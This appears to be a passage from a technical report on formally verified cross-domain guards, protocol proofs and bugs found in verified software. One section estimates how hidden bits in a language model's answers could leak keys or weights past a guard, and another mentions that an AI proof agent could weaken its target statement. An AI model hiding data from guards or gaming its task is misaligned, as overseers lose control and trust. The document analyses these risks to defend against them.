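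For the check stage, Turnstile combines the operators AND, OR, NOT, EQUAL and CONTAINS into rules about a message's labels. One rule might require that the classification equals "top secret" and that the list of permitted countries contains Australia. The specification is a short recursive function, with lines such as

eval(AND(r₁, r₂), m) = eval(r₁, m) and eval(r₂, m).

If a message lacks the label that a rule refers to, the function returns "undefined". Returning "false" would be dangerous, because the rule NOT(classification = top secret) would then be true for a message with no classification.

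To prove that the guard's code follows this function, a tool combines the compiled program with a formal model of the processor's instructions, and the theorem prover ACL2 checks the proof. The method applies to machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler. Bortz and colleagues list its preconditions, such as enough memory for the program's stack. They report a finished proof about the processor, but no completed theorem for the guard's code.

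Even if the guard's code were proved correct, its security would still depend on accurate labels. In the demonstration, software on the sending side labels the data before it reaches the guard. If an attacker controls that software and marks a secret file as unclassified, a correct rule engine will release it.

Turnstile logs the time, identifier, addresses and reason for each blocked message. It also notifies the high side when it blocks an outgoing message. Bortz and colleagues don't mention a similar notice to the low side. Such a notice would need its own security argument because it would travel in the direction that the guard protects.

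### Guardol

*Introduction to the Guardol Language and Verification System* (Hardin, Slind and colleagues, 2011) presented a programming language for guards. The tools generate both executable Ada code and logical formulas for automatic proof from the same source program. Guardol was developed partly because each vendor had its own rule language and few offered automated checking.

The language later gained regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits followed by a colon". *High-Performance Regular Expression Processing for Cross-Domain Systems with High Assurance Requirements* (Hardin and Slind, 2014) reports that a customer had asked for a filter that was impractical to write as Turnstile rules. The filter checked system log messages going from the low side to the high side. Turnstile's ordinary rules covered the other direction, checking the destination, protocol, port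 and one header field.

Their matching procedure repeatedly takes the "derivative" of a pattern. The derivative of pattern r by character x, written D(x, r), describes whatever may follow x:

w matches D(x, r) if and only if x followed by w matches r.

For the pattern "three digits", the derivative by 7 is "two digits". After three digits only the empty pattern remains, and the guard accepts the string if it ends there. A letter at any point leaves a pattern that no string can match. Hardin and Slind proved in HOL4, another proof assistant, that this procedure accepts exactly the strings that the pattern describes.

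The procedure was slow, so the running guard used a precomputed table instead. In 2014, a proof that the table always gives the same answer as the procedure was still future work, as was a verified translation to machine code. *Achieving High Speed and High Assurance in a Hardware-Based Cross-Domain System* (Hardin and Slind, 2015) reports that the table's construction had been formalised in HOL4, but reports no proof for the translation from that formalisation into a circuit.

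They wanted a circuit because many guards run on an outdated operating system, often just an old version of Linux, with flaws that attackers already know. Their design reads one byte per clock tick at 167 million ticks a second and pauses for one tick after every eight bytes. Its speed is therefore

167 million × 8/9 × 8 bits ≈ 1.2 billion bits a second.

Simulations supported this figure, but the team had not yet finished turning the design into a working chip configuration.

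Guardol also lets programmers state properties of the transform stage. In Hardin and Slind's example, a function replaces the banned word "monkey" with dashes, and the property is that no output contains the word. An easy mistake is to delete the word instead, which would turn "monmonkeykey" into "monkey". A proof attempt would expose this mistake, though in 2014 automatic proofs of this kind were also future work.

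### Guards on seL4

In 2014, Potts and colleagues wrote that developers were building cross-domain systems on seL4 and would prove that these systems enforce their information-flow policies. One such proof concerns the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor, a device from Australian defence researchers that combines video from several networks on one screen and sends the user's keystrokes to one network at a time.

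In 2018, Toby Murray and two colleagues published a machine-checked proof for a model of the compositor's control software. Murray had previously worked on seL4's information-flow proof. They could not give the keyboard a fixed classification, because a keystroke is secret while the user is working on the secret network and may be unclassified a moment later. Their method lets the classification of one piece of data depend on the value of another, here the record of which network the user has selected. The proof also handles parts of the program that run at the same time and share memory. It does not cover the running binary or the video hardware.

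vCDS, the cloud design mentioned earlier, comes from US Air Force researchers and academics. Daughety and colleagues complain that existing products are either too specialised to reuse or "ad hoc solutions" built on technology without assured security. In a second paper, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, in *Auditing a Software-Defined Cross Domain Solution Architecture*, blame the pressure to deliver systems quickly. Outsiders can't easily check the complaint because, as the first paper also objects, vendors do not publish their specifications and evaluation results. But the researchers go too far in calling vCDS the first cross-domain solution with a formally verified trusted computing base. Turnstile's processor had its separation proof 16 years earlier.

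A prototype built on seL4 inspects network traffic using classified detection rules. One virtual machine receives the traffic and another holds the rules. A guard checks that data returning to the low side has not changed and filters it by address, port and other properties. The prototype moved data to the high side at about 327 million bytes a second, 19% slower than ordinary Linux processes sharing memory. With processing included, the rate was about 151 million bytes a second, 30% slower than Linux.

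The only proofs behind vCDS are seL4's existing ones, which cover less of the prototype than its description suggests. The prototype uses an AMD server processor, and seL4's current list of verified configurations shows neither security theorem for 64-bit x86. Daughety and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified the layer that uses the processor's memory encryption, and that seL4's proofs leave out timing. They also had no way to verify that the components were configured correctly.

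The second paper offers a tool for that last problem. It reads the list of components and their permissions, works out which permissions could spread, and compares the result with the original list. In the published pseudocode, both sides of the comparison come from the same configuration file, so a permission granted by mistake would appear on both. The paper says that labels on the components trigger further checks, but the pseudocode does not show these checks. The paper also acknowledges that the tool itself is unverified.

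Peraton Labs' *CLOSURE Toolchain User Manual for C Language* (2024) describes a different approach. Developers annotate a program with its security requirements, and tools use the annotations to divide the program into domains and configure the guards. This could prevent some configuration mistakes, but the annotations would then need the same scrutiny.

### Why a data diode needs a smaller argument

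An optical data diode's fibre has a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end, so nothing on the receiving side can affect the sender through the link. This holds for every message and for any software on either side, including an attacker's, so nobody has to specify a format or prove a program correct. Inspectors do have to confirm that the hardware matches the design and that no other connection, such as a shared management network, leads back to the sender. Having so few things to check helps explain why evaluators have certified diodes at high assurance levels.

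vCDS also has a "data diode", but it is a region of memory that one component can write and another can only read. Its one-way behaviour depends on the kernel, the configuration and the processor, so it needs all the arguments that the optical version avoids.

A diode cannot inspect the content it passes. If the developer pointed a one-gigabit-per-second diode out of the weights domain, an attacker inside could send a terabyte of weights through it in about two and a quarter hours. When a pair of diodes carries data in opposite directions, security therefore depends on the filters.

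The receiver also cannot acknowledge anything. If the link loses one packet in 10,000, a file of a million packets would lose about 100, and the sender could not detect the loss. Sending everything twice cuts the expected loss to 0.01 packets if losses are independent, but it does not help if the receiver is switched off for both transmissions.

A diode that only lets data into the weights domain protects the domain's secrets but not its machines. A malicious software update passes through as easily as a genuine one, and it can corrupt the model or stop the accelerators without sending anything back. The receiving side still needs a guard to check what arrives.

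### What a correct filter still lets through

Full verification of a guard proves only that its output follows the written rules, and output that follows the rules can still contain secret information. The banned-word function would pass "m0nkey", a translation of the word or a description of the animal, because the theorem covers only the exact string "monkey".

Permitted fields can also carry hidden data. If the rules allow N different messages, each message can carry up to log₂ N bits, whatever its fields are supposed to mean. Suppose the guard releases the temperature reports in a fixed order and at fixed times, so that only the readings can vary. With 121 possible temperatures, each report can hide up to log₂ 121, or about 6.9, bits, and the 500 machines together can leak up to about 58 bits a second. If the guard reduces each reading to "normal" or "too hot", the maximum falls to about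 eight bits a second.

Free-text answers are much harder to control. Suppose an average answer is 3,000 bytes long and contains 50 places where either of two words would fit. An attacker who chooses the words can hide 50 bits in an answer that reads naturally and gives the customer correct information. At one megabyte per second, the gateway releases about 333 such answers a second.

| Traffic leaving the weights domain | Hidden bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
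|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of "normal" or "too hot" | 8 | 31 seconds | about 30,000 years |
| Reports in whole degrees | 58 | 4.4 seconds | about 4,400 years |
| Free-text answers with 50 word choices each | 17,000 | 0.015 seconds | about 15 years |

For the reports, the developer can calculate the worst case from the format and decide whether to accept it. The figure for free text is only an illustration, because an attacker could also vary the sentence order, choice of examples or punctuation. Engineers can prove that every answer is valid text, stays below a length limit and contains no forbidden strings from a list. But a rule against long strings of digits would still pass a poem whose first letters spell out the key.

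The guard could have a second language model paraphrase each answer, which would probably scramble many of the hidden bits. But nobody has a formal definition of a paraphrase that keeps the useful content and removes the rest, so engineers would have no specification to verify the paraphraser against.

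## How is a protocol proof tied to the code that runs?

The key exchange proofs described earlier are about the protocols as designed. They do not establish anything about the program that customers run until something connects it to the design, a problem called the model-code gap.

Lowe repaired the Needham–Schroeder protocol by adding the responder's name to message 2. The repair works only if the program compares that name with the name of the intended partner. If the programmer forgets this check, Lowe's attack works again, even though the proof about the design still holds. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake because an honest partner always sends the right name.

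Said and Morio (2026) point out in *From Specs to Apps* that a program can also skip other steps, use different cryptographic functions from those in the model, or contain bugs. Engineers can generate the program from the model, prove that an existing program follows the model, prove that the compiled binary follows it, or monitor the running program for departures from it.

### Letting a tool write the program

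Said and Morio cite two tools, cv2ocaml and cv2fstar, that translate protocols modelled in CryptoVerif into the programming languages OCaml and F*. *AutoTam* (2026) cites a similar tool that produces Java from a protocol notation called AnBx. For the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol, a generator would turn the pattern {Na, Nb, B}pk(A) into instructions that decrypt the message, split it into three fields and compare the first and third with stored values. Because the comparison is generated, a programmer can't forget to write it.

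The developer still has to trust the compiler for the generated language, the libraries that encrypt and send the messages, and the translator, unless someone has proved it correct. The hand-written application around the generated code must also be correct, because if it supplies the wrong partner's name, the protocol will work as proved but authenticate the wrong partner. Researchers have found bugs even in HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, and CompCert, a verified compiler.

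The larger practical drawback is that generated code has to replace the code already in use, and a company with a fast, well-tested program will usually want to keep it. Microsoft replaced the parsers in Hyper-V this way, but parsers are fairly self-contained.

### The SCION router: what the protocol must guarantee

In *Protocols to Code*, Pereira, Limbeck and colleagues (2024) verified the router of SCION, a redesign of the internet's routing system that 14 major internet providers offer and that Swiss banks use for clearing payments among themselves. The router is about 4,700 lines of concurrent Go code, which another team had written with speed in mind.

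SCION connects autonomous systems, which are networks that each belong to one organisation, such as an internet provider. The sender chooses a packet's path from segments that the networks along the way have authorised in advance, and writes the path into the packet's header. The header contains one hop field for each network. Each hop field identifies the incoming and outgoing links and includes a tag that proves authorisation. Each router checks only its own network's hop field.

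Local checks of this kind can miss a forged path. Suppose the networks have authorised the segments A–B–C–D and E–B–C–F. If each tag covered only its own hop, a sender could take B's hop field from the first segment and C's from the second, and so build A–B–C–F, which nobody authorised. SCION prevents this by nesting the tags. In simplified form, network i computes

σᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, (prevᵢ, nextᵢ, σᵢ₋₁)),

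where prevᵢ and nextᵢ are its incoming and outgoing links, kᵢ is its secret key, and MAC is a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. C's tag for the route to F depends on the tag that B issued for traffic from E. The check at C therefore fails if the packet carries B's tag for traffic from A.

Pereira and colleagues proved three properties of the whole network:

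- Path authorisation: every segment that a packet actually travels is part of an authorised segment.
- Valley freedom: a packet that has gone down from a provider to its customer never goes up again from a customer to a provider. Otherwise the customer in the middle would pay to carry other people's traffic.
- Loop freedom: a packet never crosses the same link twice.

### Why Tamarin and ProVerif were not enough

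Both tools can handle an unlimited number of sessions, but SCION also has no limit on the size of a message or the number of participants, because a header has as many hop fields as the path has networks. In a protocol like Needham–Schroeder, every message has a fixed number of fields and every session has two parties. SCION's properties also have to hold for every possible network layout and every possible set of authorised segments. Whether they hold depends on more than one router, since a loop or a forged path involves several networks. The attacker may also hold the secret keys of some networks, and the model has to exclude the attacks that nobody could prevent in that case, and no others.

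A person would naturally prove such properties by induction on the length of the path, using facts that hold for lists of hop fields of any length. Pereira and colleagues judged that Tamarin and ProVerif could not do this, so they used Isabelle/HOL, where they could state and prove those facts themselves. They split the proof across three models connected by refinement.

| Model | What it contains | What is proved there |
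|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Packets and links, but no cryptography; the attacker may combine authorised segments freely | Valley freedom and loop freedom |
| Concrete | Tags, and an attacker who can read and inject packets anywhere and holds some networks' keys | Packets still follow only authorised segments |
| Decomposed | A separate model for each router, with explicit steps for receiving and sending | The earlier properties still hold |

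In the abstract model, path authorisation holds trivially because the attacker can choose only from authorised segments. The team could therefore rule out valleys and loops before introducing cryptography, then deal with forged tags separately. Ordinary refinement can destroy secrecy (Morgan's paradox), but it preserves invariants, including path authorisation, valley freedom and loop freedom.

### From the model to the router's code

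The next step used Igloo, a method for combining proofs about protocols with proofs about programs. From the decomposed model's description of a router, Igloo extracts a specification of everything a router may receive and send. In simplified form, it allows a router to send packet m′ on link i only if the router has received a packet m such that

- the tag in m's current hop field is correct,
- that hop field names i as the outgoing link, and
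- m′ is m with the current position moved on by one.

The team then used Gobra, a largely automatic verifier, to prove that the Go code meets this specification. Gobra checks each function separately against a handwritten contract, much as in Amazon's proof. Developers can therefore change one function without redoing the proofs of the others, as long as its contract stays the same. The team also used Gobra to prove that the router does not crash, misuse memory or let concurrent threads corrupt each other's data, and that it finishes processing every packet.

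Igloo's own theorem, which its designers proved in Isabelle, joins the two halves. With B(x) again standing for the behaviours of x, it gives

B(routers in their network) ⊆ B(decomposed) ⊆ B(concrete) ⊆ B(abstract).

The three properties therefore hold for the routers' code too. The proof adds nothing to the program, so it does not slow the routers down.

The work uncovered critical bugs in both the protocol and the code, even though both had already gone through extensive review and testing. SCION's developers confirmed the bugs.

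The proof relies on the Go compiler and runtime system, the operating system, the hardware and the part of SCION that authorises paths. Pereira and colleagues wrote contracts for the external libraries but did not verify that the libraries satisfy them. They also translated the extracted specification from Isabelle's notation into Gobra's by hand, a mostly mechanical step.

The verification assumes, without proof, a few lemmas that relate the bytes of a packet to the abstract packet in the model. If one of these lemmas is wrong, the theorem could describe a different packet from the one on the wire.

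### Proofs about cryptographic source code

Other teams have applied this approach to cryptographic libraries, which protocol proofs usually assume are correct. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into a mathematical model in Lean. Engineers then prove that the model matches a specification based on the published standard. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), the team has released its code, specifications and proofs for the hash function SHA-3 and for ML-KEM, the standardised successor to the Kyber mechanism in Signal's handshake. The proofs cover the Lean model, so they apply to the Rust code only if Aeneas translates it correctly.

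*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents a system in which AI writes the proofs. Given contracts for a library's main functions and a set of trusted mathematical facts, the system verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, without changing the executable code. It also verified the portable version of a ChaCha20 cipher implementation. The proof does not cover the faster versions in the same package, which use SIMD instructions to process several numbers at once. To know whether the proof applies, a user has to find out which version a given machine runs.

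### Proving the binary: AlphaProof Code and Signal

A proof about source code holds for the compiled program only if the compiler is correct. seL4's developers removed that assumption on some processors by comparing the binary with the C code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, presents proofs that connect a protocol's security properties directly to machine instructions. It applies the method to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, compiled for 64-bit Arm (AArch64).

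Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the machine. For example, the instruction that adds registers X1 and X2 and stores the result in X0 has the meaning

X0′ = (X1 + X2) mod 2⁶⁴,

with the other general registers unchanged and the processor moving on to the next instruction. The model also has to describe memory and the operating system's responses to a program's requests. A proof then combines the effects of many instructions to show, for instance, that a stretch of machine code computes the next key as the specification requires.

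The proofs cover PQXDH, the handshake discussed earlier, and the Triple Ratchet, which changes the keys during a conversation. For each message, a ratchet computes

(cᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = KDF(cᵢ),

where KDF is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The program encrypts one message with mᵢ and deletes both mᵢ and cᵢ. A thief who later steals cᵢ₊₁ cannot recover mᵢ, which gives forward secrecy, but can compute every later key in the chain. The two sides therefore regularly mix in a fresh shared secret s, replacing their root key r with KDF(r, s). A thief who knows r but not s is shut out again, and this recovery is called post-compromise security. The Triple Ratchet adds a post-quantum source of fresh secrets, the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, recounts that his company, Cryspen, worked with Signal on the formal analysis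 of that component from the start of its design.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report proofs of forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and secrecy of the handshake. These proofs differ in strength. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer.

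### What the 6.5 million lines rest on

AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean for these proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* attributes about 1.2 million of them to reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million to reasoning about the binary. The summary of DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the total only as over three million. Lean's kernel checks these lines, so nobody has to read them. The system accepts a proof only if it matches the specification that people have approved. Otherwise, an agent could finish its task by weakening the statement it was supposed to prove.

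People do have to read the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that the theorem depends on. At 100 lines an hour, one reviewer would need about 260 hours for these, and more than 30 years of full-time work for the proofs. A mistake in the specifications or model, like the missing lower limit in the reactor example, could make the theorem true but irrelevant. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that most of their effort went "not into proofs but into specifications", which is a more useful guide to the project's difficulty than the size of the proof.

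The proofs also make assumptions about the cryptographic primitives, the basic operations such as encryption and key agreement. One kind of mathematical assumption is that no efficient attacker can break the operation. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the low-level cryptographic components also appear in the proof as contracts, so an error in the code behind one of them could invalidate the result. The proof of curve25519-dalek might cover some of this code, but someone would have to show that its contracts match DeepMind's and extend the proof from the Rust source to the binary.

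As a test, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into copies of the program. For each copy, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that it violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which may only mean that the prover didn't find a proof. It shows that the specifications were strict enough to exclude these two bugs, but not that they would exclude every serious mistake. The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

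EconoTimes reports that the binary DeepMind verified was a small command-line program linked with libsignal, and that the proofs cover only the parts of libsignal that set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages in them. The proofs leave out key generation, so they would not detect a faulty generator that produced only 65,536 different keys, few enough for an attacker to try them all. They also leave out group chats, the screen on which users read their messages, and the phone's operating system. The Signal app on a phone is a different binary from the one DeepMind verified, even where it contains the same library.

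Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation. Whether they are the first depends on the exact wording, since Pereira and colleagues had already connected such guarantees to the source code of a deployed router. Their proofs do, however, cover the binary of a messaging library, which is a substantial advance. Signal is also pursuing a proof at the source-code level through Signal Shot, a joint project with the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation (Lean FRO, 2026).

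### Watching the program run

All these proofs require access to the program, and usually a great deal of work on it. Monitoring requires less. A monitor compares what a program does with the model and reports any step the model does not allow. Said and Morio used a monitor called SpecMon on Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web.

SpecMon reads rules in the same language as Tamarin, so analysts can use closely related versions of one model for proof and for monitoring. A rule might allow a program in the state Start(x) to move to the state Next(h(x)), where h is a hash function. Tamarin treats h(x) as a formula. SpecMon waits until the program calls its hash function, records the input x and the result y, and moves to Next(y). If several rules could match an event, SpecMon tracks all the possibilities until later events show which one is right. If no rule can match an event, it reports a violation.

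The team obtained these events by adding reporting code to Signal Desktop's libraries and by intercepting function calls in WhatsApp Web with Chrome's developer tools. The model also had to describe the exact byte layout of each message, a detail that models made only for proof tend to omit.

The Signal model combines PQXDH, the Double Ratchet (the older key-changing mechanism), the management of several sessions, and Sealed Sender, which hides who sent a message. The team had no earlier model of WhatsApp, whose source code is not public, so they built one from recorded runs. That model, the instrumentation and the experiments took three person-weeks. The observed runs of both applications conformed to their models, and Tamarin proved authentication and the secrecy of the first shared key for both models.

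The comparison revealed undocumented differences between Signal's library and WhatsApp's modified version of it, in the code that changes the keys. DeepMind's proof about Signal's binary therefore does not carry over to WhatsApp's library, although the headline of ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) says the project proved that WhatsApp's encryption works.

Tamarin also reproduced, in both models, a known weakness that can make post-compromise security fail for a conversation as a whole. Two devices may keep several sessions with each other, and the rules for choosing among them can undo the recovery that each ratchet provides. This is consistent with DeepMind's theorem, which concerns the handshake and the ratchet, but users care about the conversation and may assume that a proof about the ratchet covers it.

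### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can check only the runs it observes. In normal use, it would miss the forgotten comparison in the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol, because a run with an honest partner fits the model. It would detect the error only if a tester sent a message containing the wrong name and the program replied, since no rule permits that reply. Said and Morio therefore combined monitoring with fuzzing. They also planted security faults, which the monitor detected.

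The method can't detect failures that leave no trace in the recorded events, such as side channels, leaks from memory and careless storage of keys. It also assumes that the program may have bugs but is honest, since a malicious program could make the recorded calls correctly while sending copies of the messages by another route. The user must also trust the code that records the events, the browser's own encryption and the monitor's initial information. The team has so far used the method for development, testing and auditing. Running it permanently would first require automating the instrumentation.

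Permanent monitoring would also create a new risk for the example gateway, because the recorded events include the inputs and results of cryptographic functions, some of which are secret keys. The monitor would have to run inside the weights domain, and its reports would have to pass through the guard like all other outgoing traffic. Otherwise, an attacker could use the monitor to steal the keys.

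## Where have errors been found in verified software?

Several groups have searched for errors in software with machine-checked proofs and found some in almost every system they examined. Most of the errors were in the unverified code that connects the verified code to networks, disks and other programs. Others were in specifications, proof-checking tools, or the software on which the finished program runs. In the cases below, no code with a checked proof violated the property it was proved to have.

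Some of these errors never affected a running program, but a wrong specification or an unchecked proof gives no protection when a programmer later changes the code.

### Searches from 2011 to 2018

The three older studies tested versions that are now long out of date, but two of them searched the verified parts unusually hard for errors.

Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and described it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, because if a valid program gives different results under two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 errors to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers.

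CompCert, a verified compiler, produced wrong code because of six errors, all in the front end, which reads the C program. The proof did not cover that part of the compiler. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false, apparently because the compiler had treated −1 as a very large positive number.

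Two more errors came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the size limit of an instruction's 16-bit field, so the compiler produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the field. The assembler (the tool that turns instructions into binary) rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. The team also found a handful of crashes.

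Csmith found errors in every other compiler's middle end, which optimises the program, but none in CompCert's. The team used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert's development version produce wrong code, and failed. This is strong evidence for the proof, because the team had designed Csmith mainly to find middle-end errors. The evidence covers only the kinds of program that Csmith could generate, which did not include floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion. Other methods found many more errors in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding any (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020).

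*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and its proof concerns the protocol that keeps the copies consistent. The team read the code and specifications, simulated network and disk faults, and checked for errors known from other systems. They found 16 errors: two in specifications, three in verification tools and 11 in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, disk and operating system.

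Nine of the 11 shim-layer errors could crash or hang a server. Verdi's server treated each read from a network connection as a whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. It also used spaces and line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's text contained any, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. When saving its state to disk, it erased the old copy before the new one was safe, so a crash then lost data.

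Two of the 11 errors lay beneath the shim code. A standard library that Chapar used could keep the start of an oversized message and attach it to a later one. In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof about that function still held because it did not cover memory use.

One error was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. With that code off, a duplicated network packet could charge a customer twice if the requests were payments. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they did not think the property they had proved included exactly-once execution.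 In Chapar, a check in an example program could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

The tool errors were more alarming. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message. If the prover crashed, the notice came in a later message, so the tool reported success for any program, even one that claimed "false" was true. Such a crash was easy to provoke because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. On Linux and macOS, a user who interrupted the verifier received a report that it had found no errors. All three errors were in code around the prover rather than in its reasoning. More recently, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in Lean that made a false proof appear checked.

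The team spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for errors in the verified protocols, but found none.

FSCQ is a file system with a proof about what data survives a crash. In 2018, researchers tested it with CrashMonkey, a tool that performs a few file operations, simulates a crash and checks whether the saved data is still there. FSCQ lost data despite an explicit command to write it to disk. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to C. FSCQ's developers acknowledged and fixed the error.

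Finding this error took only 300 tests, each with a single file operation. The same tests found nothing in Yxv6, another verified file system. About 254,000 tests found no new errors in two unverified Linux file systems, ext4 and xfs, while btrfs and F2FS had ten between them. Years of heavy use had apparently protected ext4 and xfs against this kind of error at least as well as the proof protected FSCQ.

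### HACL* and libcrux

In 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software argued in public about how much verification had achieved in two cryptographic libraries. Cryspen maintains both libraries, and Symbolic Software sells security audits.

The older library, HACL*, supplies code to Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan (2026) gives Cryspen's account of it in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. The tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified F*. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C, called stubs, adapt this code to each platform. In nine years, the developers found errors in the specifications twice. Users found errors in the stubs more often, for example in code that handles byte order on processors the team had not tested. Bhargavan reports no errors in the verified code itself. He has an interest in the result and doesn't say how many stub errors there were,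 but many outsiders have reviewed and tested the code and could have contradicted him.

libcrux, the newer library, is written in Rust. It reuses code from HACL* and adds newer algorithms such as ML-KEM, whose code Cryspen verifies by translating it into F* with a tool called hax. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) recounts that in November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda got different keys from the same starting value on two computers. On processors without a particular instruction, the library used an unverified substitute, which passed the wrong arguments. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced this bug himself, in code that his test machines never ran.

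Symbolic Software then reported five further flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a public key:

- hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter, which returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. It then repeated values that must never occur twice with one key, much as KRACK did in WPA2. A gateway that encrypted 1,000 messages a second with one key would reach that point in about 50 days.
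- hpke-rs also left out a check that its own standard requires, which let an attacker force a predictable key.
- In libcrux, one malformed message could crash the program. The verified decryption function correctly returned an error, but the unverified code that called it assumed no error could occur.
- libcrux altered the random seed for one type of key too early, which reduced it from 256 unpredictable bits to 251. Symbolic Software acknowledges that 251 bits are still too many to guess.
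- libcrux accepted two forms of the same signature, which can confuse systems that use signatures to identify transactions, such as Bitcoin.

GitHub advisories support much of this list. CVE Reports' *The Verification Theater* (2026) covers an advisory on the two hpke-rs flaws, and its *High Assurance, Low Availability* (2026) covers another that includes the crash and the altered seed. Symbolic Software says it proposed repairs that Cryspen closed, and that Cryspen merged the same changes four days later.

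In his reply, Bhargavan acknowledged the faulty substitute and an error in unverified code around HACL*, but not the flaws in hpke-rs. He wrote that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invited people to look for some. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors, two in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof.

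The first specification error concerns rounding. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor before dividing, and then dropping the remainder, has the same effect:

correct: ⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

specification: ⌊(3329y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The number 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, belongs in the formula for shortening, which divides by 3,329. Someone seems to have copied it from there. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

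Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. The specification is wrong, but this claim is true only for the first four values. For d = 11, both formulas give 0 when y = 0, and they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

The other specification error was a missing conversion step in encryption. ML-KEM keeps some polynomials in a transformed form that makes multiplication faster, and it has to convert them back before adding them to ordinary ones. The error in the proof was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, would each fit in a single bit.

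In all three places, the Rust code was correct but the mathematics used to verify it was wrong. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because Cryspen's build files set F* to accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. One file exempted the module that would have exposed the specification errors. Another exempted slow modules by default, including the one with the false lemma, and no automated run changed this setting. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed both modules as fully verified. The GitHub advisories do not cover these three errors, so the main evidence is the source code that Symbolic Software quotes. The rounding error and the false lemma are clear from the quoted lines.

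Bhargavan's statement remains true in a narrow sense, because none of Symbolic Software's three examples involves a verified function that computes a wrong result. But code is not verified until a machine has checked its proof. His statement that every change must pass verification before Cryspen accepts it is also hard to reconcile with these settings. In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan had presented libcrux's ML-KEM as formally verified, but in his 2026 account he says that the proofs cover many of its core modules.

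According to the same slides, Cryspen's proof work on the Rust code also exposed KyberSlash, a flaw in several other implementations of Kyber. These implementations divided secret numbers, and the time a division takes can depend on the numbers. Cryspen's checker forbids division of secrets.

Symbolic Software overstates its case in places. It claimed that none of the five flaws it reported involved subtle interactions between verified and unverified code, but the crash is a simple example of such an interaction. Its broader charge, that Cryspen promised more in its publicity than its proofs delivered, has more support. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that sides with Symbolic Software, quotes Bhargavan admitting to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

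The number of reported flaws has kept changing. flyingpenguin lists 13, nine in unverified code and four in verified code. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) listed 16 across six projects. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the preprint behind the campaign, had gone through 16 revisions by late June and added a comparison with verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library.

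### A compression library and a blockchain

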